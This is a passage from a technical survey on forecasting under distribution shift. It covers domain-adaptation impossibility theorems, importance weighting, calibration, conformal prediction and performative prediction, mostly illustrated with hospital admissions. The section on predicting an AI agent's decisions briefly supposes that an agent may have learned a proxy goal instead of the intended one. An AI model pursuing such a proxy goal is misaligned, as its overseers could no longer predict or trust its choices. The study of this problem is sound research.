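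Even a few target outcomes can be valuable. Redko and colleagues describe how to weight them against the source data and when to drop the source data. Both depend on the *VC dimension* of the rules, which measures their flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way, and is 1 for a temperature threshold. Roughly, a forecaster should ignore the source data once the number of target outcomes exceeds the VC dimension divided by the square of $\frac{1}{2}d + \lambda$. In the example, this cutoff is $1/0.17^2$, or about 35 days. With rules of VC dimension 20, it would be about 700 days.

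### Impossibility theorems

In general, no algorithm can avoid these terms by using the target inputs, even under covariate shift, where the relation from inputs to outcomes stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* for a learner that receives any number of source cases with outcomes and any number of target inputs without outcomes. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough for success. But if covariate shift is assumed in place of either one, then for every algorithm and every sample size there is a problem on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the target cases wrong.

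One of the proofs is a version of the two-worlds argument. Source inputs lie on the odd multiples of a small number and target inputs on the even multiples, so the two sets interleave and the divergence is tiny. Every source outcome is 0. The target outcomes are all 0 in one world and all 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both domains, so a single relation between inputs and outcomes can fit both domains. Any model's error rates on the target inputs in the two worlds add up to 100%.

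This construction looks like a trick that depends on the lack of common inputs. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the difficulty remains under much more favorable assumptions. In addition to covariate shift, they assume that:

- inputs are at least half as likely in the source as in the target;
- the forecaster considers only two rules, "always yes" and "always no";
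- one of these rules is perfect in the target domain, and the divergence is zero.

A single target outcome would reveal which rule is right. Without one, as Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the source and target samples together contain at least

$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\epsilon + \delta))\,|X|}$$

cases, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs, $\epsilon$ the error the forecaster will tolerate and $\delta$ the accepted probability of exceeding it. If a hospital describes patients by 40 yes-or-no questions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible profiles. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, the hospital needs at least 810,000 patients.

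A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source contains all profiles equally often and the target contains only half of them. The outcome is "yes" for every profile in one of these halves and "no" for every profile in the other. The source outcomes are then evenly mixed, so the learner can find out which outcome belongs to the target only by finding a profile that appears in both samples. As in the birthday problem, this becomes likely only when the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of profiles.

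Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes does not remove the problem either. If there are 20 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome can differ only between patients at least a third of a unit apart, a second theorem of Ben-David and Urner gives the same minimum of 810,000.

Most of these cases can be target inputs without outcomes, which are often cheap to collect. *Domain adaptation* (2014) identifies assumptions under which a large enough unrepresentative sample lets a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, do as well as one trained on target data. The impossibility theorems rule out an algorithm that succeeds even in the worst case that meets their assumptions, but forecasting across a typical pair of hospitals may be much easier. A forecaster who relies on this needs some reason to think the two hospitals are alike in the ways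 that matter.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a forecaster can count each past case in proportion to how common its input has become. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the input densities in the source and target, the weight and the resulting identity are

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}, \qquad E_T[\text{loss}] = E_S[w(x)\,\text{loss}]$$

The identity holds because $p_S$ cancels when we write the right-hand side as an integral. If days above 32°C go from two a year to twenty, each such day in the hospital's records gets a weight of 10, and every other day gets a weight of about 0.95. The weighted average of past errors then estimates the error in the new climate.

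The method needs overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also occur in the source. No past day can stand in for a 38°C day if the hospital has never had one. Large weights also waste data, because a few cases dominate the average. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the new climate has twenty hot days a year, the hospital's 3,650 past days provide about as much information as 2,500 days from that climate. If it has a hundred, the figure drops to about 260. The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the means of 20 independent, normally distributed inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, 3,650 past days provide about as much information as 25 days from the new conditions.

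Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit the whole relation, because the weights then determine where it fits best. In an example from the impossibility paper, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The forecaster must use a single threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which gets every target case wrong. Weighting counts only the source cases above 0.9, which moves the best threshold to 1 and gets every target case right.

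In the second example, the target outcomes are all 0 because the relation has changed. The unweighted rule now gets every target case right and the weighted rule gets every one wrong. The source data and target inputs are the same in both examples, so the forecaster cannot use them to decide whether to weight.

### Invariance, causes and physical law

A forecaster with data from several environments, such as hospitals or decades, can look for relations that are the same in all of them and ignore the rest. For example, ten extra flu cases might always lead to four extra admissions the next day at each of three hospitals, while ten extra blood tests go with nine extra admissions at the first, five at the second and one at the third, because each laboratory has its own rules about who gets a test. An invariant model uses the flu cases and ignores the tests. It is less accurate at the first hospital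 than a model that uses both, but is more likely to stay accurate at a fourth.

This works only if the known environments differ in the same respects as the new one. If all three laboratories had followed the same rules, the relation with blood tests would have looked invariant too. Even the relation with flu could fail at a fourth hospital where most patients are vaccinated. The practical gains are also uncertain. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) cites theoretical work on settings where invariance methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooling all the data, and experiments in which carefully tuned pooling is highly competitive on standard benchmarks.

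A related method transforms the inputs until source and target look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which this fails despite a low source error, because inputs relate to outcomes differently in the source and the target. For instance, one hospital has temperatures from 0 to 20°C and fills up on the colder half of days, while another has temperatures from 20 to 40°C and fills up on the hotter half. Subtracting each hospital's lowest temperature makes the inputs identical. A rule that predicts a full hospital below 10 is then right every day at the first hospital and wrong every day at the second.

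A causal model supplies more information than a purely statistical one because it specifies which variables influence which others. Suppose cough medicine sales predict hospital admissions because infections drive both. If a pharmacy chain halves its prices, sales rise and a purely statistical model forecasts more admissions. An analyst who knows the causal structure can disregard the extra sales, because the price cut doesn't change how infections lead to admissions. The method fails if the analyst has the structure wrong, for example by overlooking a common cause, or if the change does affect how infections lead to admissions.

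When two explanations fit the same observations, a physical law can decide between them because it also applies outside the observed range. A dropped ball falls 4.9 meters in the first second. A straight line through the start and that point puts it at 9.8 meters after two seconds, while the law of gravity gives 19.6. The same formula gives a bad forecast for a feather because it omits air resistance. Weather models combine physical equations with approximations for processes such as cloud formation. Scientists tune these approximations to past observations, so they may not hold in new conditions. Forecasters of hospital admissions and share prices have no comparable law to start from.

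### Predicting an agent's decisions

The target of a forecast can also be a decision. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an AI agent's choices in new conditions from its past behavior. They start with assumptions that make the task easier: the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, the observer can see the utility of each outcome, and the internal model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the conditions where the observer has watched the agent.

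In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, B works for everyone and A works for half. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

The 40% contribute $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ to B's advantage in the overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at this blood pressure. The agent might believe that B would work for all of them and A for none, or the reverse, so the advantage it expects from B could be anywhere from $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ to $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the observations. The success rates are 80% for B and 20% for A in one model, and 40% for B and 80% for A in the other. The observer therefore can't predict which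 treatment the agent will choose.

In this simple case, the observer can rule out a treatment when the known difference exceeds the unobserved share of patients. If 90% of patients had already been at the new blood pressure and B's known advantage were still 0.2, B's total advantage would lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the agent would choose B.

The agent's decisions are harder to predict when it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that in this case no record of past behavior rules out any decision, because the expected advantage can be anything from −1 to 1. Data on the new patients' characteristics narrow the range somewhat. If the share of patients at the given blood pressure rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons, and the agent knows the new share, the lower limit on B's advantage among those patients is −0.55. Knowing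 the causal structure can narrow the range further, as can watching the agent in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables.

Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the range. In the example with the second drug, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the agent's beliefs may differ from the observed frequencies by a total variation distance of 0.1. The agent may also have learned a proxy goal instead of the intended one. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the intended outcome occurs, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the lower limit is −1.

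These limits apply to an observer who has only behavioral data. Bellot and colleagues argue that the limits are a reason to design or infer agents' world models, since knowing the model directly would remove some of the ambiguity. An agent that does not consistently maximize anything could be harder to predict than the theorems suggest.

### Adversarially chosen domains

Dwork and colleagues study a forecaster who has data from many hospitals and wants a diagnostic rule for a rural hospital with no data. They assume only that some rule has an error of at most $\alpha$ at every known hospital. They don't assume that the new hospital resembles the others, so an adversary could have picked all the hospitals.

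Under these conditions, nobody can guarantee a low error at the new hospital. The goal is instead to do almost as well there as the worst of the rules whose error is within a limit $\beta$ at every known hospital. This guarantee is strong if all of those rules work at the new hospital, but very weak if some of them fail badly there, as in the two-worlds argument.

With $k$ hospitals and rules of VC dimension $d$, the number of patients needed in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

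$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \alpha)^2}\; k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The factor $k$ appears because each bad rule might fail at only one hospital, which forces the forecaster to collect plenty of data at every one. The lower bound holds even if the good rule makes no errors at all at the new hospital.

The forecaster needs data from far fewer patients if they also accept comparison with rules that fail at a small fraction $\gamma$ of the known hospitals. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, because data from a random selection of hospitals is enough. For 1,000 hospitals, with $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 10\%$, $d = 100$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives about 4.1 million patients for the strict version and 82,000 for the version with $\gamma = 5\%$. The second guarantee is weaker because the worst surviving rule may already have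 failed at 50 hospitals.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that a small number of diagnosed patients from the new hospital does not reduce the worst-case requirement at the old ones. The requirement remains until the new sample is roughly large enough to learn from on its own. That takes on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ patients, where $\epsilon$ is the extra error the forecaster will accept, or about 10,000 patients for $\epsilon = 10\%$. One target outcome was enough in Ben-David and Urner's problem because there were only two rules to choose between.

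## Theory: guarantees that hold whatever happens

The impossibility theorems concern a forecaster who sees no outcomes from the new conditions. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can keep certain measures of error low on every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. These guarantees assume nothing about the data-generating process, so no distribution shift can invalidate them. They are compatible with the impossibility theorems because they are weaker. Each one either compares the forecaster with a baseline, which may itself be poor, or controls an average over many rounds.

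Most of the results use the same game. In each round $t$, the forecaster chooses a probability $p_t$ that an event will happen, the adversary chooses the outcome $y_t$ (1 if it happens, 0 if not), and each then learns the other's choice. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and react to earlier forecasts. In the examples below, the event is that the hospital runs out of beds.

### Regret

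*Regret* is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best competitor in a given set, picked with hindsight. If the loss is the Brier score and the competitors are constant forecasts,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - y_t)^2 - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a - y_t)^2$$

A method has low regret if $R_T/T$ shrinks toward zero on every sequence. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that achieve this against constants, linear functions of the inputs, or a panel of $N$ experts. With experts, the forecaster's average Brier score exceeds the best expert's by at most $\ln N / (2T)$. For ten experts and 1,000 days, the difference is at most 0.0012.

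The hospital therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of ten models will cope best with a shift. But if the best of them scores 0.30, the hospital can still score as badly as 0.3012 under the guarantee, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% every day. Perdomo and Recht stress that nobody can guarantee beforehand that the baseline will fit the data.

A shift can make the baseline poor. Suppose the beds run out on 10% of the first 500 days and 90% of the next 500. The best constant forecast for the whole period is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting 10% and then 90% would score 0.09. A forecaster could say 50% every day and have no regret against this baseline, despite missing the shift completely.

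*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) offers a partial remedy. One version of its method bounds regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds, measured against the best combination of simple rules for that stretch, so the baseline for the second 500 days can be a forecast of 90%. The bound is loose on short stretches, so the guarantee is weak for the first days after a shift. The main version has the guarantee only for the whole sequence. On four real streams of yes-or-no outcomes, it had the lowest Brier score on two and came close to the best method on the other two.

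### Calibration on any sequence

Let $n_T(p)$ be the number of rounds in which the forecaster announced $p$, and $m_T(p)$ the number of those in which the event happened. The usual measure of calibration error is

$$\mathrm{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \big|\, m_T(p) - p\, n_T(p) \,\big|$$

If the analyst announces 30% on 100 days and the beds run out on 36 of them, those days contribute 6 to the error.

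No deterministic method can keep this error low on every sequence. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first presented in 2005) describes the standard counterexample, which comes from the statistician Philip Dawid. The adversary works out the next forecast and makes the event happen exactly when that forecast is below 50%. Every round then adds at least 0.5 to the error.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomizing the forecasts solves this problem. For example, the forecaster might toss a coin to choose between 45% and 55%, and the adversary has to choose the outcome before seeing how the coin lands. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomized method can keep the expected calibration error over $T$ rounds to the order of $T^{2/3}$ against any adversary. The error per round is then of the order of $T^{-1/3}$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows.

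*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) explains the exponent $2/3$ as a tradeoff between rounding error and random error. If the forecaster uses only $N$ evenly spaced probabilities, rounding to them adds an error of about $T/N$. Chance adds about $\sqrt{T/N}$ at each of the $N$ values, or $\sqrt{TN}$ in total. The two errors are equal when $N = T^{1/3}$, which makes each about $T^{2/3}$.

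Nobody improved on this exponent for more than two decades. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) then lowered it by a small, unspecified amount and proved that an adversary can force an error of the order of $T^{0.54389}$. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit improvement, an exponent of about 0.6629. With a million rounds and all constants set to 1, that reduces the error from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower limit is about 1,800.

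This error measure treats forecasts of 50% and 50.01% as unrelated. If the event happens in half of all rounds, a constant forecast of 50% has no calibration error. Changing each forecast by a different tiny amount raises the error to about $T/2$, because no two forecasts are then equal. *Smooth* calibration error avoids this by grouping nearby forecasts. Forecasters can keep it on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proves that no method can achieve a better rate against every adversary.

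A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose the beds run out every second day, giving outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated over any even number of days. It also has no regret against other constants, since 50% is the best of them. But it has no *skill*, meaning it does no better than quoting the long-run frequency. Its Brier score is 0.25, while an analyst who noticed the pattern would score 0.

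A forecaster can also miss a shift and still be calibrated. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second half. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day misses this change but is calibrated over the whole period.

### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues start with the test that the forecasts must pass and derive the forecasts from it. They imagine a player called Skeptic who bets against the forecaster. Before each forecast, Skeptic commits to a stake $S_t(p)$ for every probability $p$ that the forecaster might announce, and then gains $S_t(p)(y_t - p)$. The forecasts fail the test if Skeptic becomes rich.

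As long as the stake varies continuously with $p$, the forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever making money:

- If the stake is zero for some $p$, announce that $p$, and there is no bet.
- If the stake is positive for every $p$, announce 1. Since $y_t - 1$ is never positive, Skeptic cannot gain.
- If the stake is negative for every $p$, announce 0, for the same reason.

A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so this covers every case. Skeptic's bets can represent many standard tests of probability forecasts, including a test of calibration. The resulting forecasts pass whichever test the bets represent, on any sequence. Against Dawid's adversary, the forecasts settle near 50%, and an observer who can measure them only to finite precision can't detect the miscalibration.

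Perdomo and Recht illustrate the idea with a simple test, in which the average forecast has to match the average outcome. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and announces 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The table applies this rule to six days at the hospital, where an outcome of 1 means that the beds ran out.

| Day | Total before | Forecast | Outcome | Total after |
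|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts and the outcomes both add up to 3, so their averages match. After $T$ days, the averages differ by at most $1/T$ on any sequence. But the forecast was wrong on four of the six days. The total after each day equals that day's outcome, so the rule repeats yesterday's outcome. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, it is wrong every day after the first.

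More demanding tests lead to better forecasts. Vovk and colleagues built a method from a test of calibration and ran it on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. Its forecast probability of a one fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, whereas a forecast based on the frequency of ones so far would still have been about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the method's forecast rose toward 100% but lingered around 50% on the way. However, this is one artificial sequence, and the theorem does not guarantee how quickly the method reacts.

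Vovk and colleagues call calibration "far from sufficient" for good forecasts and suggest letting the tests depend on the inputs. A hospital could then require calibration on cold Mondays as well as overall. Each added test rules out more of the useless forecasts. But someone has to choose tests that will matter in the future, and Perdomo and Recht point out that "no algorithm can guarantee the future will look like the past".

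### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's forecasts into intervals with a stated coverage. In the most common version, the analyst fits the model to part of the data and records its absolute errors on the rest. If the hospital has 99 such errors and wants 90% coverage, the analyst takes the 90th smallest, say 18 patients. If the model forecasts 132 admissions tomorrow, the interval is 114 to 150.

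If 99 past errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in their combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. This holds even if the model is bad, though the intervals will then be wide. But if a neighboring emergency department closes and admissions rise by 30, the past errors no longer indicate how large the new ones will be.

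Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, handle such changes by adjusting the intervals after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the miss rate that the analyst uses to set the interval on day $t$. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider interval. With $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$ if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, the update is

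$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1 and the hospital has three misses in a row, it falls to 0.055, 0.01 and then −0.035. Below zero, the interval includes every possible number of admissions. It stays that way for at least a week, until enough successes have brought $\alpha_t$ back up.

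This also explains why the method works on any sequence. A negative $\alpha_t$ makes a miss impossible, so the next step is upward. An $\alpha_t$ above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the next step is downward. As a result, $\alpha_t$ never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. If $M$ is the number of misses in $T$ rounds, adding up the updates then gives

$$\left| \frac{M}{T} - \alpha \right| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

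For a target of 0.1, a step of 0.05, a starting value of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is $(1 + 0.9/0.05)/1000 = 0.019$. The hospital will have between 81 and 119 misses, whatever happens to its admissions. After only 100 rounds, the limit is 0.19, which allows a miss rate of up to 29%. Larger steps tighten the bound and speed up the reaction to a shift, but they also make the intervals swing between very wide and very narrow. The method also requires prompt data on each outcome, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

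Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90% and a step of 0.005. They plotted coverage over moving two-year windows for four of the twelve stocks they examined. They chose these four because intervals with a fixed $\alpha_t$ clearly failed on them, as happened with the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed about as close to 90% as chance alone would allow. But when they measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the forecast volatility, coverage swung much more widely, even though the long-run guarantee is the same for both measures.

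### The average and the particular day

Intervals can satisfy the bound on the average miss rate without being useful. An interval that includes every possible number nine times in ten and is empty the rest of the time has 90% coverage on any sequence. Perdomo and Recht describe a similar rule for forecasting a level that admissions should stay at or below on 90% of days. The forecast is the highest possible number whenever the share of successes so far is 90% or less, and the lowest possible number otherwise. The rule uses no admissions data, yet after 1,000 rounds its success rate is guaranteed to be within 0.0009 of the target, a bound about twenty times as tight as the one for the adaptive intervals.

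One way to exclude such tricks is to require the right coverage within groups of rounds, such as Mondays or days with a high forecast. Perdomo and Recht show that randomized forecasts can achieve this too, if the outcomes come from distributions that are not too concentrated at single values. But the coverage is still an average over the rounds in each group.

Fang (November 2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that no procedure with bounded intervals can extend the guarantee to a particular day. For any chosen day, there is a process with the same past under which that day's interval almost certainly misses. As in the two-worlds argument, the forecaster can't tell from past data which process is the real one. The forecaster has to fix the interval before the outcome occurs, and an unannounced shift can move the outcome outside any interval that doesn't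 include every possible number. For example, the hospital's interval might be 114 to 150 patients on a day when a disaster brings 400.

The average guarantee still holds because one miss in 1,000 rounds changes the average by only 0.001, and the forecaster can widen later intervals to compensate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over the data stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. If a hospital uses these intervals to plan staffing, the misses may cluster in the days just after a distribution shift, when it most needs the forecast.

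Fang used a simulation to measure how much of this problem remains. Each run lasted 10,000 periods, with shifts after periods 4,000 and 7,000, and the target miss rate was 5%. Because the simulated process was known, Fang could calculate each interval's true probability of missing. For each method, the table gives the highest average of these probabilities reached at any time, as a median over 500 runs.

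| Method | Average since the start | Average over the last 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 7.9% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Fang's procedures | 3.9% | 0.1% |

Fang's procedures add a safety margin to the count of misses and give no bounded interval when another miss could push the miss rate above the target. The version that controls the miss rate since the start gave no bounded interval in 16% of the first 4,000 periods and in 3% of later ones. The version that controls it over the last 500 periods gave none 96% of the time, so it met its target mostly by giving no useful forecast.

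A forecaster who wants informative intervals with reliable coverage on individual days has to assume something about the shifts. Gibbs and Candès study a process that moves between hidden states. They prove that if the right setting for $\alpha_t$ changes little from one day to the next, the miss rate on a given day is close to the target on average. The step size that minimizes their bound is proportional to the square root of the typical daily change in that setting, but a forecaster would rarely know the size of that change in advance.

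## Theory: forecasts that change what they forecast

In adversarial games, outcomes may respond to forecasts in any way. Most real responses are more regular. For example, drivers who hear of a traffic jam take another road. Long before machine learning, economists asked whether a forecaster who accounts for such responses can publish a forecast that comes true.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about society in general and set them apart from predictions of natural events.

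### A forecast that comes true once published

Two papers published in 1954 examined whether a public forecast can come true when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast can draw voters toward the leading candidate or toward the underdog. Let $p$ be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $R(p)$ the outcome that follows its publication, on the same scale. The forecast comes true if $R(p) = p$, which makes $p$ a *fixed point* of $R$. Both papers prove that a fixed point exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

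Simon's argument can be shown on a square plot with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The line for $R$ starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

Suppose the hospital publishes the probability that its beds will run out tomorrow. If it announced 0%, the true probability would be 80%. Every 10 points added to the forecast lower the true probability by 6 points, because managers postpone more operations and divert more ambulances:

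$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

If an analyst ignores the response to the forecast and announces an 80% chance that the beds will run out, they run out on only 32% of such days. But a forecast of 50% matches the actual rate, since $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

The analyst can find this number without knowing $R$ by repeatedly announcing the frequency that followed the previous forecast. If the first forecast is 80%, the next four are 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 50%. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 50% from the previous one and 60% as far away.

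The same procedure fails when the response is stronger. If $R(p) = 1.1 - 1.2p$, limited to values between 0 and 1, the fixed point is still 50%, but each correction makes the error 20% larger. From 80%, the forecasts go to 14%, 93%, 0% and 100%, and then alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The analyst could instead move halfway toward the last frequency each time, which gives 47% and then 50%.

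Even the procedure that converges is slow. Estimating one frequency to within 5 percentage points requires about 380 independent days, so four corrections would take over four years. During that time, $R$ could shift for outside reasons. If the analyst announces 50% and the beds run out on 65% of days, this could mean that 50% was never the fixed point, or that a neighboring emergency department has closed.

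If $R$ has a jump, a correct forecast may not exist. This can happen with Dawid's adversary, who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and similar thresholds are common where people use predictions to make decisions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, even one that is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

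### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas applied similar reasoning to forecasts of a policy's effects. The *Lucas critique* is that relationships in historical data partly reflect how people behaved under the old policy, so those relationships may change when the policy does. Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made related arguments decades earlier, but Lucas directed his at the large models that governments were using to choose policies.

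The standard example is the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches firms' expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. For decades, firms expect inflation of 2%. In years when it reaches 4%, unemployment is 4%. A model fitted to these decades forecasts that a government can keep unemployment at 4% by holding inflation at 4%. But once firms expect inflation of 4%, unemployment returns to 5%.

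This is a conditional shift, since the same inflation now goes with different unemployment. More data from the old policy would have made the analyst more confident in the wrong forecast. Lucas's remedy was to model people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources, and then work out how people would behave under the new policy. This assumes that what is modeled stays constant when policy changes, which may be more plausible than assuming a constant relationship between inflation and unemployment, but can also fail. The critique also provides no estimate of how large the change will be, so it gives a reason to doubt a policy forecast without showing how to correct it.

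### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field by letting the data-generating process depend on the model in use. Machine-learning researchers had mostly assumed that the process was fixed. The economists of 1954 had studied a single public forecast of a total, whereas a modern model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people can respond by changing the model's inputs as well as the outcome. For example, a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other applicants rearrange their accounts to look safer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) adds a medical example in which a triage system causes a covariate shift: it changes which patients arrive but not how their symptoms relate to their conditions.

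Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. The *distribution map* $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that follows when someone puts the model to use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ affects both the predictions and the data, so there are two definitions of a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from deploying it, no other model would have a lower loss. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's loss is measured on the data that results from deploying that model.

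A version of the coin-tossing example in the 2020 paper shows the difference between stable and optimal forecasts. Suppose that on cold days, doctors who hear that beds are running out send patients in early to secure one, so a forecast of $p$ leads to a shortage with probability $R(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p$. The stable forecast is the fixed point, 75%. Its expected Brier score is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, which leads to a shortage on 76.7% of cold days and has an expected Brier score of 0.1833. It overstates the risk by almost 7 percentage points but scores better because it makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

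Analysts usually respond to a distribution shift by retraining the model on new data. When the model itself causes the shift, each retrained model causes another one. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which this process settles at a stable point. It depends on three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$, the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.
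- $\beta$, which limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss.
- $\gamma$, which measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum.

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data therefore change the gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. A loss with curvature $\gamma$ turns this into a change of at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ in the position of the minimum, which is where retraining puts the next model. When $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round brings the two models closer together, and there is a unique stable model $\theta_{PS}$. After $k$ rounds,

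$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

For a single probability and the Brier score, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the steepest slope of $R$, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. This agrees with the hospital's corrections, which converged when the slope was −0.6 but not when it was −1.2. When the condition doesn't hold, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does.

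Stable models are also easier to recognize than optimal ones. To check stability, an analyst collects data while the model is in use and tests whether another model fits them better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking optimality means comparing the model with all the others, each on the data that its own use would produce. Nobody can see those data until someone uses that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected while a stable model is in use give no reason to change it, even if a much better model exists.

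A stable model may still be nearly optimal. If changing the data by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$, every stable model is within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. On cold days at the hospital, this limit is 20 percentage points and the actual distance is 8. All of these results assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, so they don't cover shifts with outside causes or people who learn from experience.

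### Learning and steering

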